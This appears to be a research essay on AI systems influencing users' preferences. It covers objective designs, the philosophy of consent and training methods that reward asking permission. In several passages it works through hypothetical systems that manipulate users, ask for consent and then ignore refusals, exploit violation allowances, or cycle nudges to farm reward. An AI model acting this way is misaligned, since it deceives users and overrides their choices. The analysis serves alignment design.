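This avoids the lock-in that the initial reward causes. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his natural state after one step of inaction. The system therefore shows him one conspiracy theory, which his starting self scores 100, and then leaves him alone, because his natural self scores every later step.

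But the natural-shifts reward ignores how the system's actions affect the person. If nobody pushed Derek, he would go on dreaming of being a poet, so an assistant that serves that dream pushes him into poetry. Path-specific objectives have the same weakness, because they also score actions by how preferences would develop by default.

The constrained real-time reward closes this gap by forbidding influence altogether. The system maximises real-time reward, but it may use only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's cognitive states exactly as they would be under inaction:

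$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Limiting how far preferences may move from a baseline keeps Derek and Bob safe, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy that satisfies this constraint is to do nothing. A tutor could not make a pupil enjoy mathematics, even if the pupil asked.

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", allows influence if every reachable version of the person considers the system's policy at least as good as inaction. A version is reachable if some policy could bring it about. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ qualifies if

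$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

The system must pick a qualifying policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

### Why ParetoUD leaves Bob alone

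Over ten steps, Bob in his natural state scores inaction at 100 in total. If the system shows him one conspiracy theory and does nothing in the other nine steps, he scores that plan at −10. Each conspiracy theory lowers his total by 110, so he would reject any plan that includes one, or even a small chance of one, which leaves inaction as the only plan that qualifies.

Bob the conspiracy theorist disagrees, scoring ten steps of inaction at −1,000 and ten conspiracy theories at 1,000. But he cannot veto inaction, even if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him, because inaction always passes a comparison with itself. ParetoUD therefore protects people only from harmful plans, not from harmful neglect.

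The veto also extends to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. Suppose the tutoring program could make a pupil hate mathematics through a long propaganda campaign. That version of the pupil is then reachable and can block every lesson, even though nobody intends to create it.

The table shows what a system would do under each objective. It covers Bob, Derek, Diana (the tired woman whom an AI trainer could nudge to exercise) and a news reader whom clickbait would disillusion. In the news reader's case, showing ordinary news counts as inaction.

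| Objective | Bob | Derek | Newsreader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait | Leaves her on the sofa |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news | Leaves her on the sofa |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news | Leaves her on the sofa |

ParetoUD does permit influence in another of the paper's examples, with a dubious result. A man would like to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and gets a score of −1. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two.

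The plan qualifies because every version of the man prefers drinking two units of water to drinking one. The anxious version scores the outcome −5, but anxiety lowers his score by the same amount however much he drinks, so it doesn't affect how he compares the plans. The man gets the water he wanted but feels worse than before. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this is acceptable.

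### Harms's penalty on all change in values

Max Harms uses inaction as a baseline for a different purpose, in an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms's formula rewards an AI for empowering a person, which means making outcomes depend more on what the person does to pursue their values. An AI might do this by replacing the person's values with ones that are easier to act on, so Harms multiplies the reward by a second factor:

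$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

$V$ stands for the person's values, $\pi$ for the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ for doing nothing. The similarity is 1 if the AI leaves the probabilities of different values unchanged and 0 if the two distributions do not overlap. An AI that empowers someone by 20 but reduces the similarity to 0.4 scores 8, while one that empowers them by 10 and leaves their values unchanged scores 10.

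Harms offers this only as a stopgap and knows that it penalises good changes along with bad ones. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Harms admits that it would discourage an AI even from "talking about the history of philosophy". Worse, if a conversation had already changed someone's values, the AI could raise its score by undoing what the person had learned.

Harms replied to Byrnes that the penalty covers only ultimate values. This answers the objection about true information for simple facts, such as a shop's opening hours, but not for philosophy lessons, novels or frank conversations about how someone treats their family. These can all be valuable because they change what a person cares about.

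### Why distance cannot show whether a change is welcome

Suppose two people come to care more about animals by the same amount, one after months of discussing ethics with a chatbot that presented the arguments fairly, and the other after talking to a chatbot that invented atrocities. If they started with the same values and would have kept them without the chatbots, any penalty based on how far their values moved is the same for both. Byrnes makes a similar point about proposals to limit an AI's overall impact on the world, since good advice and manipulation can both have large effects by changing someone's goals.

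Bob's case and Diana's are mathematically identical, so a more refined baseline would not solve the problem. All three objectives in the table leave Diana on the sofa for the same reason they leave Bob alone. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs information from outside the model, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges.

A baseline is more useful as a warning. It can show that a new feed is moving thousands of users in a direction they would not otherwise have taken, so that people can examine the change and decide whether to allow it. Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar use, flagging feeds for investigation.

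Another way to relax the limit is to set a separate allowance of influence for each request. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy would expect it to change some of their views, so the AI could be allowed as much influence as such teaching normally has. The allowance would have to specify the kind of influence as well as the amount, because otherwise the AI could use it for propaganda.

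None of the distance penalties depends on whether the person agreed to the change. An assistant that described the change and got the mushroom-hater's agreement before helping them enjoy mushrooms would lose as much reward as one that secretly changed the same person's tastes.

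## What it takes to consent to a change in one's own preferences

The mushroom-hater's agreement seems to make the change in tastes acceptable, so a designer has to know when such an agreement is valid. The usual rules for consent assume that people will want roughly the same things when they live with the result as when they agreed, but changing their preferences can make that false.

### Preferences about preferences

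Ashton and Franklin sort cases by whether people like something and whether they approve of liking it. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes exercise but wishes they didn't has a "guilty hatred". Both attitudes involve a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. A feed that learns from clicks detects what people like but not whether they approve of liking it, so it can give them what they like while changing them in ways they don't want.

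Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's later preferences, such as the mushroom-hater's wish, a conative preference. They note that having a guilty pleasure does not imply one. People may be embarrassed by their taste in films without wanting to lose it, so a system cannot assume that they would welcome a change. Influence that goes against someone's conative preferences is unwelcome. Ashton and Franklin also think it is bad for a recommender to block such wishes, because this could trap people in preferences they want to change.

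Preference-change preferences cover the method of change, so a person can want a new preference and still object to how an influence produces it. The mushroom-hater might happily learn to like mushrooms through good cooking but object to hypnosis, although either could produce the same taste. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that subliminal methods violate autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences.

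A system that knew all these preferences would still have reason to ask, because they can conflict or change. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences relatively stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant changes what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) is less confident that meta-preferences are stable. People who value their child-free lives may adopt a child, then come to value parenthood more and to prefer being the kind of person who does.

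A person can want to be different without having consented to being changed, because consent is something a person does. Many people wish they enjoyed exercise but would still be annoyed to find that their phone had been trying to make them enjoy it. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, notes that consent makes the difference between borrowing and stealing.

### What the person has to know

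Singh lists criteria for valid consent. The person must communicate their consent, act without coercion, have true and complete beliefs about the matter, be mentally fit and pay attention. The party seeking consent must not mislead or dominate them. These criteria largely match four conditions for medical consent: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and competence. Patients can usually also withdraw consent, which adds a fifth condition, revocability.

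Ashton and Franklin compare disclosure to film classification, which warns viewers what a film contains but not how it will affect them. To consent to a change in their preferences, people mainly need to know the effect. An assistant would have to say what change it expects, how long the change is likely to last, how it would bring the change about and who would benefit, but it can disclose only effects it can predict.

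Longer terms of service would not help. Singh describes the standard approach in computing, "notice and choice", in which a company states what it will do with people's data and asks them to accept. People accept almost anything, because the terms are complicated and people cannot negotiate them. They also have little idea how companies will later combine the data. A notice saying that a feed "may affect your interests" would have the same problems.

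The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot understand some changes in advance, however good the disclosure. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or what it is like to be them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* uses tasting durian for the first time as an example of epistemic transformation, and becoming a parent as an example of both kinds. Paul (2019) imagines Dracula inviting someone to become a vampire. That person could learn everything a human can know about being a vampire and still not know what it is like.

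Critics reply that people can know enough to choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems reasonable to look inside because others enjoyed it. Paul answers that people who decide this way rely on others' valuations, when a choice about whom to become should rest on their own.

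Sarah Moss argues that even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman doesn't thereby know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is one half, because she may belong to a group whose experience is different. Similarly, if an assistant told a user that "90% of people were glad they did this", the user wouldn't thereby know that their own chance of being glad was 90%.

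Consent is still possible under Paul's argument. Patients can validly consent to operations unlike anything they have experienced, provided they understand the risks and know which things nobody can tell them. Paul suggests that people can rationally choose a transformative experience in order to discover what it is like and who they will become. An assistant could ask for consent on those terms, but it would mislead people if it presented the result as a benefit they could already judge.

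Liking mushrooms would hardly transform anyone, and neither, probably, would most changes that an AI system causes. Gradual change is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia article observes that love can transform people through steps that are not transformative in themselves, such as a smile, a coffee and a dinner. Likewise, someone might willingly begin every conversation with a chatbot companion without ever agreeing to the attachment that develops.

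Small steps can also make consent easier. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions in reversible stages, such as living together before marrying. Agnes Callard describes people who want to appreciate wine before they can tell what there is to appreciate. Their partial grasp of its value is reason enough to begin, and they understand more as they go on. An assistant could ask such people for consent again at each stage, when they know more about what they are agreeing to.

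### Voluntary agreement under unequal power

The forum post *Consent across power differentials* asks how anyone can respect the wishes of someone they have great control over. For example, a babysitter may know from experience what a child will feel and say in each situation the babysitter could set up. The babysitter can then produce, even inadvertently, whatever they treat as a sign of agreement. The post assumes good intentions, so the problem does not depend on anyone being selfish.

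An assistant that can predict its user's answers is in a similar position. It might ask about mushrooms just after the user has missed out on a friend's risotto, or choose the wording most likely to get a yes. A surgeon also knows much more than a patient, and people don't usually think this invalidates the patient's consent. But a surgeon cannot test thousands of ways of asking on other patients, as a company can with its users.

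According to the post, asking once is probably not enough, because people need room to change their minds and to notice things they could not have anticipated. The post also suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the inequality of power, though that inequality probably can't be removed completely.

### How steady people's judgements are

Competence normally means a person can reason about the decision when they make it. But even competent people may answer the same question differently on another day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with moral judgements. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and how much the patient used to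 drink.

The study had up to five sessions, no more than three days apart. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients to keep people from recognising the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide, so careful thought did not guarantee a stable answer.

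Some people also seemed to change how they made decisions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many people came to rely on fewer features. The choices alone do not show whether they were getting tired, in which case an AI system should ignore the change, or had worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow it.

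Nobody was trying to influence the participants, so these figures show how much answers vary on their own. The study used imaginary dilemmas over two weeks and did not ask anyone for consent. But if consent were equally unsteady, a system could often get it by asking repeatedly. For example, if someone who would normally refuse a change says yes 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, a system that asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one yes. Requiring a yes on two separate days, with only one request each day, lowers the chance to 4%.

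### Which self can give or withdraw consent

People can normally withdraw consent when they stop wanting what they agreed to. After their preferences have been changed, they may no longer want to withdraw it, or they may want to cancel a safeguard they set up earlier against that change.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man, and that her husband cannot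 release her from a promise she made to someone else.

Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who asks a friend never to hand over cigarettes, even if the smoker begs. The friend can refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, without treating the smoker as two people. Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests for fast food is similar if she later orders because of a craving. But if she has calmly decided that she cares less about her health, the assistant needs a stronger reason to refuse, namely that the earlier Alice has authority over the later one.

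Parfit's account also makes it doubtful that people have the authority to consent for their later selves. He notes that if a later self is like another person, one can plausibly bind only one's present self. The young Russian may be able to hold his wife to her promise, but it is less clear that he can consent on behalf of the landowner he will become.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, lets every self count. The present self makes the decision, but it averages the values that past, present and future selves would place on the outcome, giving some more weight than others. In one of the book's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values self-direction, so police work doesn't appeal to her, but she expects that it would teach her to value conformity. Suppose that her past and present selves value life as a police officer at 2, the future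 self that police work would create values it at 18, and all her selves value conservation work at 6. If $w$ is the weight of the future self, joining the police is better when

$$2(1-w) + 18w > 6$$

which holds when $w$ is more than a quarter. With one past, one present and one future self, equal weights would send her to the police.

Pettigrew rejects giving equal weight to the values of all a person's selves, because this would often imply that people should adapt their values to whatever world they live in, even an oppressive one. He gives less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's. If a future self's satisfaction counted fully towards consent, a system could justify almost any change by making the result enjoyable enough, as it could with real-time reward.

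Giving the present self most of the authority also has a drawback. In the 2021 paper, Pettigrew observes that people who bind their later selves take away options those selves would have chosen, which many philosophers regard as a loss of autonomy. The person as a whole may be in control of their life even though one of their selves no longer is.

### Legitimate change

If people cannot reliably withdraw consent after a change, they at least need to be able to stop it while it is happening. This idea is central to Nora Ammann's account of legitimate value change. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems must neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, so we can judge this without deciding whether the old or new values are better.

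Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. One person finds it boring but suspects there is something in it, and listens closely for weeks until they enjoy it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The first person directed the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it. The cult largely took this control away from the second. A third person watches many jazz videos because a recommender keeps suggesting them. Ammann considers this case unclear, since the person could have stopped but never chose to begin, and the feed may have weakened their ability to reflect on what they were watching.

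One objection is that some good changes may have to be irreversible once they begin, just as stopping halfway across a dangerous bridge can be worse than going on. Ammann accepts that a rule based on legitimacy will sometimes forbid changes that people would have been glad of, but fears that having no such rule would lead to worse results.

### Whether consent is necessary

People constantly change one another's preferences without asking. Friends lend each other novels, teachers make dull subjects exciting, and universities often say they hope to transform their students. Parents shape the preferences of children too young to consent. If all influence on preferences required prior consent, much of ordinary life would be wrong. Asking can also be pointless, because people may have to hear an argument before they can tell whether they want it to change their minds.

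One reply is that adults tacitly consent to such influence when they choose friends and enroll in courses. A company could then claim that people consent to a feed's influence by using it. Singh describes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who held that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. If residence is enough, the government rules people who never agreed in the same way as those who did, and saying that they consented adds nothing. The same is true if opening an app counts as consent to whatever it does.

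Ordinary influence comes with protections. Friends can argue back, and a student has several teachers who disagree with one another. An AI system can push millions of people in the same direction, and its training may have given it an incentive to do so. This difference supports requiring a system to get consent, though only when it chooses what to do for its effect on someone's preferences, not whenever it influences them. Even that rule would prevent some good, since an assistant could not encourage a lonely user to value company more without asking first.

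### Whether consent is sufficient

Derek, the reluctant poet, would readily agree to let his assistant push him into poetry, but he would then hate being a poet. His agreement could meet every condition for consent, because he may know that he will be unhappy and want to be a poet anyway. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. That is a good reason to let Derek try poetry, but it doesn't oblige an assistant to push him, or to keep pushing once he is miserable.

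Singh asks whether it is right to rely on the consent of someone who is desperate. A lonely person might fully understand what it means to let a chatbot make them fonder of it, and agree because nobody else is available.

Valid consent removes one objection to influence, that the person had no say, but a change in someone's preferences can also affect other people. The Russian's change of heart matters to the peasants, who would lose the land. If millions of voters agreed to let an assistant make them slightly more conservative, each agreement might be valid, but those who refused could still complain that they have to live with the election result.

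### One influence, a kind of influence, and approval afterwards

Consent can cover a single influence, as when someone who hates mushrooms agrees to a month of recipes meant to change their tastes. Informed consent is easiest to get in this case, because the assistant can describe one change and one method. But if it asked about every small influence, people would soon click through its questions without reading them, as they do with software licences.

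Standing consent is permission given in advance for a kind of influence. Diana, who is tired on the sofa, might have signed up for nudges from her AI trainer on a day when she felt energetic, so that they would continue when she was tired. If she can cancel instantly, the permission fails when she wanted it to work, but if she can never cancel, she has given up control. She could agree that cancellations take effect the next morning, which would give her a night to reconsider and still let her quit.

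Standing consent also becomes outdated, since people's values change even when nobody is influencing them. It could expire unless the person renews it, but by then the system may have influenced how they decide. Pausing the influence before each renewal would reduce this problem, though it could not undo a lasting change.

A person's later approval of a change in their preferences cannot serve as permission, because it comes after the change. Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. The new parent comes to love the child, learns what the government did and is glad of it. Thaler and Sunstein's test for an acceptable nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The government's policy passes this test but still seems to violate the parent's autonomy. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul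 and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

The same thing can happen with small choices. In Pettigrew's book, a reader choosing between a spy thriller and a romance knows that they will get caught up in whichever they read and be glad they picked it. Since they would be glad either way, they should choose the romance, which they prefer now. Similarly, if a user would approve of whatever an assistant did to them, as Alice did, their approval is no evidence that it acted well. But if people still object to an influence after it has changed what they want, something probably went wrong, so it is worth asking them afterwards even if they gave permission beforehand.

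## Objectives and training signals that reward asking

People can validly agree to a change in what they want, but ordinary training gives an AI system no reason to seek their agreement, so a designer who wants the system to ask has to reward asking. Ashton and Franklin, who proposed that recommenders ask first, thought that existing remedies, such as path-specific objectives and penalties for departing from a random feed, could not distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Their short position paper contains no algorithm or experiment, so most of the design still has to be worked out.

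### What the proposal requires

A system that asks before it influences people needs five parts:

1. A forecast of how an item or a reply would change what the person wants.
2. A threshold that determines which changes are large enough to ask about.
3. A description of the change that the person can understand.
4. A binding answer, so that a refusal prevents the influence.
5. A record of what the person agreed to, which the person can inspect and revoke.

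The forecast is probably the hardest part, and Kanwal and Tran list it among the field's open problems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built a user model in 2022 that makes such forecasts, but it was badly wrong about one feed, even with simulated users.

A single threshold is unlikely to suit everyone. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which 203 Americans imagined training a personal assistant in 2049. For each kind of data and each app, they could always allow sharing, never allow it, or allow or refuse it for now and have the assistant ask again next time. The same person would often share their location with one app but not another, and few requests got the same answer from everybody. The survey covered data sharing, but there is little reason to expect people to agree more about changes to their tastes.

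To help with the description, Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show users its current estimate of their tastes, with examples from their history. Someone who has watched several musicals from the 1970s could reply that this was a passing whim, and the recommender would then treat those choices as an anomaly. This would also correct the starting point of the forecast.

Even a clear refusal may fail to stop an influence already under way. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a user withdraws consent mid-task, another AI agent working on the task may continue as if the consent still held. Companies that received the user's data earlier may also have stored it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke a permission, although most of the commercial agents it examined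 do.

### Transition rewards, penalties and constraints

A designer then has to put consent into the training objective. If the reward for moving between cognitive states that Carroll and colleagues suggested also depended on the person's answer, the objective might be

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Big[ R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + G_{\theta_t}(\theta_{t+1}, c_t) \Big]$$

where $c_t$ is the person's answer (yes, no or never asked) and $G_{\theta_t}$ is the score that the person, as they are before the change, gives to the change. The mushroom-hater might give a high score to acquiring the taste after agreeing to it, and a low score to acquiring it without being told. The dependence on $c_t$ is essential. If $G$ reflected only whether the person would welcome the change, a system that could guess this would have no reason to ask.

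A system can collect positive scores for welcome changes repeatedly. Suppose Diana's AI trainer earns a bonus whenever she goes from tired to energised. She becomes tired again when it stops nudging her, so it could alternate between nudging and neglect to earn the bonus each time. Negative scores can also create a bad incentive. If Bob the conspiracy theorist dreads losing his beliefs, the system would lose reward when his sister talks him out of them, so it would have a reason to prevent the conversation. $G$ should therefore apply only to changes that would not have happened under the baseline.

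More simply, the developer can subtract a fixed penalty, $\lambda$, from the reward whenever the system influences someone without permission. A hard constraint is stricter still and rules out any policy that does this, however much reward it would earn.

### How large the penalty must be

Neither paper calculates a penalty, but an extension of Bob's case shows how large it might need to be. Suppose a system has ten steps with each user. Seventy percent of its users are like Bob in his natural state, so they score the first conspiracy theory −100 and each later one 100. The other 30% welcome the influence and score every conspiracy theory 100. Asking takes one step and scores −5. To simplify the arithmetic, a step in which the system does nothing scores 0 instead of Bob's usual 10.

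If the system influences everyone without asking, it earns 1,000 from each user who welcomes the influence and 800 from each of the others:

$$0.3 \times 1000 + 0.7 \times 800 = 860$$

If it asks and obeys the answer, it has nine steps left with the users who say yes and earns nothing from the rest:

$$0.3 \times 900 - 5 = 265$$

Asking becomes the better plan only when $\lambda$ exceeds the difference, 595. But this assumes that the system must obey the answer. Otherwise, it could also plan to ask and then ignore a refusal.

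| Plan | Average reward after the penalty |
|---|---|
| Influence everyone without asking | 860 − λ |
| Ask, then influence everyone anyway | 755 − 0.7λ |
| Ask, then obey the answer | 265 |
| Do nothing | 0 |

When $\lambda$ is below 350, the system does best by not asking. Between 350 and 700, it does best by asking everyone and then influencing them all, because it pays the penalty only for the 70% who refused. Obeying the answer becomes the best plan only above 700. A developer who set the penalty at 600 would get a system that always asks and never obeys a refusal. (With 10 points for each idle step, the figure of 595 falls to 532 and the figure of 700 to 610.)

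Both figures grow with the horizon. Over $H$ steps, asking and obeying beats silent influence when

$$\lambda > 70H - 105$$

and obeying a refusal beats ignoring it when

$$\lambda > 100(H - 3)$$

With a horizon of 100 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 6,895 to make silent influence the worse plan, and 9,700 to make the system obey. Developers often don't know a system's effective horizon, so a penalty that works in testing may be far too small once the system interacts with people for months.

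If the penalty applies at every step of unauthorised influence, its size no longer has to depend on the horizon. In this example, 100 per step is enough however long the interaction lasts, because a converted user never yields more than 100 per step. The developer would still need to know the most that a changed user could yield. If the change outlasts the influence, the penalty would also have to last as long as the change.

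A hard constraint requires neither figure. Under it, asking and obeying is the best plan with either ten steps or 1,000. It is also less restrictive than the constrained real-time reward, which would forbid influence even on the 30% who want it. But in practice developers may have to tolerate a few violations, and a system that maximises reward will use whatever allowance it has. If the limit is 1% of a million users, the system gains most by influencing 10,000 people who said no.

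### The five constraints of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran also favour constraints, though their constraints do not concern consent. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, a system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being over a whole trajectory but may use only policies that satisfy five conditions. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values.

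Inner coherence limits conflict between these layers. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers favour different choices in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ gives later conflict less weight, then the total must stay within a tolerance:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works longer hours to support their family until the work undermines family life. Alice has a similar conflict, between wanting fast food and wanting to be healthy. Her assistant could reduce that conflict by helping her resist the food, but also by soothing her until she no longer cares about her health.

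Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole trajectory $\tau$, as judged from their final preferences:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

This would catch influence that people come to regret, but not what happened to Alice, who ended up content, or to Bob, who is now a conspiracy theorist and glad of the conspiracy theories. Like the final reward, it relies on people's judgment after the system has changed them. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring approval over a period of time as an alternative, which would help if the period began early enough.

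Bounded influence limits the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$$

The baseline can vary by setting. An educational program might be compared with a human tutor instead of with inaction, which would let it make a pupil enjoy mathematics about as much as a good teacher would.

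The formula can miss large effects because it compares averages. A system that was equally likely to push someone left or right could have a large effect and still register no influence. Kanwal and Tran also intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. It would therefore allow a sudden jump to just below the limit but not a slow drift past it.

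Epistemic integrity requires that a system not be expected to increase the factual error in any belief $b$ that affects the person's preferences:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big] \leq \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

This excludes Bob's conspiracy theories and the chatbot that invents atrocities to make someone care about animals. It also excludes misleading uses of the truth, such as telling someone about recent plane crashes to make them overestimate the danger of flying, because it concerns the accuracy of the resulting belief. It does not apply to moral disagreements.

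The last condition, empowerment under uncertainty, has no formula. The more uncertain, conflicted or unstable the system's estimate of what someone wants, the more it should favour policies that preserve the person's ability to shape their own future. Of the conditions, this one comes closest to giving the system a reason to ask, but a system could also satisfy it by waiting and saying nothing.

An assistant could meet all five conditions without asking permission. It could secretly add a few more mushrooms to each meal until the mushroom-hater enjoys them. The person's tastes would then match their wishes, they would be glad of the change, the change would be small, they would believe nothing false about mushrooms, and they would have more dishes to choose from.

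Consent could be a sixth condition, and it would fit Kanwal and Tran's model. They separate the actions that a system learns from the "interaction structure", which is how it presents information, frames options and elicits input. Designers and institutions control that structure, so they could build in a request for consent rather than rely on the system to learn to ask. Kanwal and Tran have not tested any of the conditions, and they leave the choice of measures, tolerances and baseline to later work.

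### Clarifying questions scored by what follows

Developers already know how to train chatbots to ask what a user means, and some of those methods could be adapted to train them to ask for permission. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) observe that raters usually compare single replies, which makes a complete answer that guesses what the user meant look better than a question. In their method, the rater answers the chatbot's question, reads its next reply, and only then judges whether the exchange gave them what they wanted.

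They tried this on factual questions with simulated users, each of whom had a particular answer in mind. Three small language models proposed six clarifying questions for each query, and training favoured the ones that led to the expected answer for the most users. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, training favoured the direct answer. The test set contained 1,960 queries, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

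| Model | Always answers directly | Always asks, trained on examples | Always asks, single replies scored | Always asks, next answer scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring the next answer worked best for all three models, but the models were not as good at knowing when to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let them choose, they asked about 56% to 61% of the time and scored between 24.3 and 29.1. Llama 2's choices matched human judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with the 52.1% expected from random choices at the same rate.

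To adapt this method to consent, a designer could give each simulated user a view about which changes to accept. The user would answer the chatbot's request for permission, see what it did next, and score the exchange by whether it kept to the answer. The designer would also have to reverse the rule for ties, because influence with permission and influence without it can leave a person in the same state. If ties went to the more direct reply, training would favour not asking.

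### Rewards over many turns

*CollabLLM* looks further ahead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply $m_j$ by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging the reward for the whole of it:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f}\big[R^*(t^h \cup \{m_j\} \cup t^f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $t^h$ is the conversation so far, $t^f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The reward $R^*$ combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured a full program that made several unrequested assumptions, but the multi-turn reward favoured asking about them first.

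Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on editing documents, programming and mathematics. They compared it with two versions without this training, one plain and one told to ask questions. The trained model's task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the better of the two. They then had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants. Compared with the plain version, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The version told to ask questions wasted time on unnecessary ones, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

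The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a test that was not part of its training. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

A similar reward could subtract $\lambda$ whenever a simulated conversation changes the user's preferences without permission. The simulation would have to run long enough to show what the system does after a refusal, since otherwise the system would be rewarded for asking even if it then ignored the answer. But a longer horizon also lets more kinds of influence raise the reward. In *CollabLLM*, the user's goal $g$ stays fixed, so a chatbot can't raise its task score by changing what the user wants. The engagement rating isn't tied to a fixed goal, so a chatbot could raise it by making the user easier to engage.

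### Judging in hindsight

Raters can also be wrong about consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that feedback given right after a conversation depends on what people expect to happen next, so a chatbot can earn better ratings by making them too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the outcome of the user's decision, and the rater sees this outcome before giving feedback.

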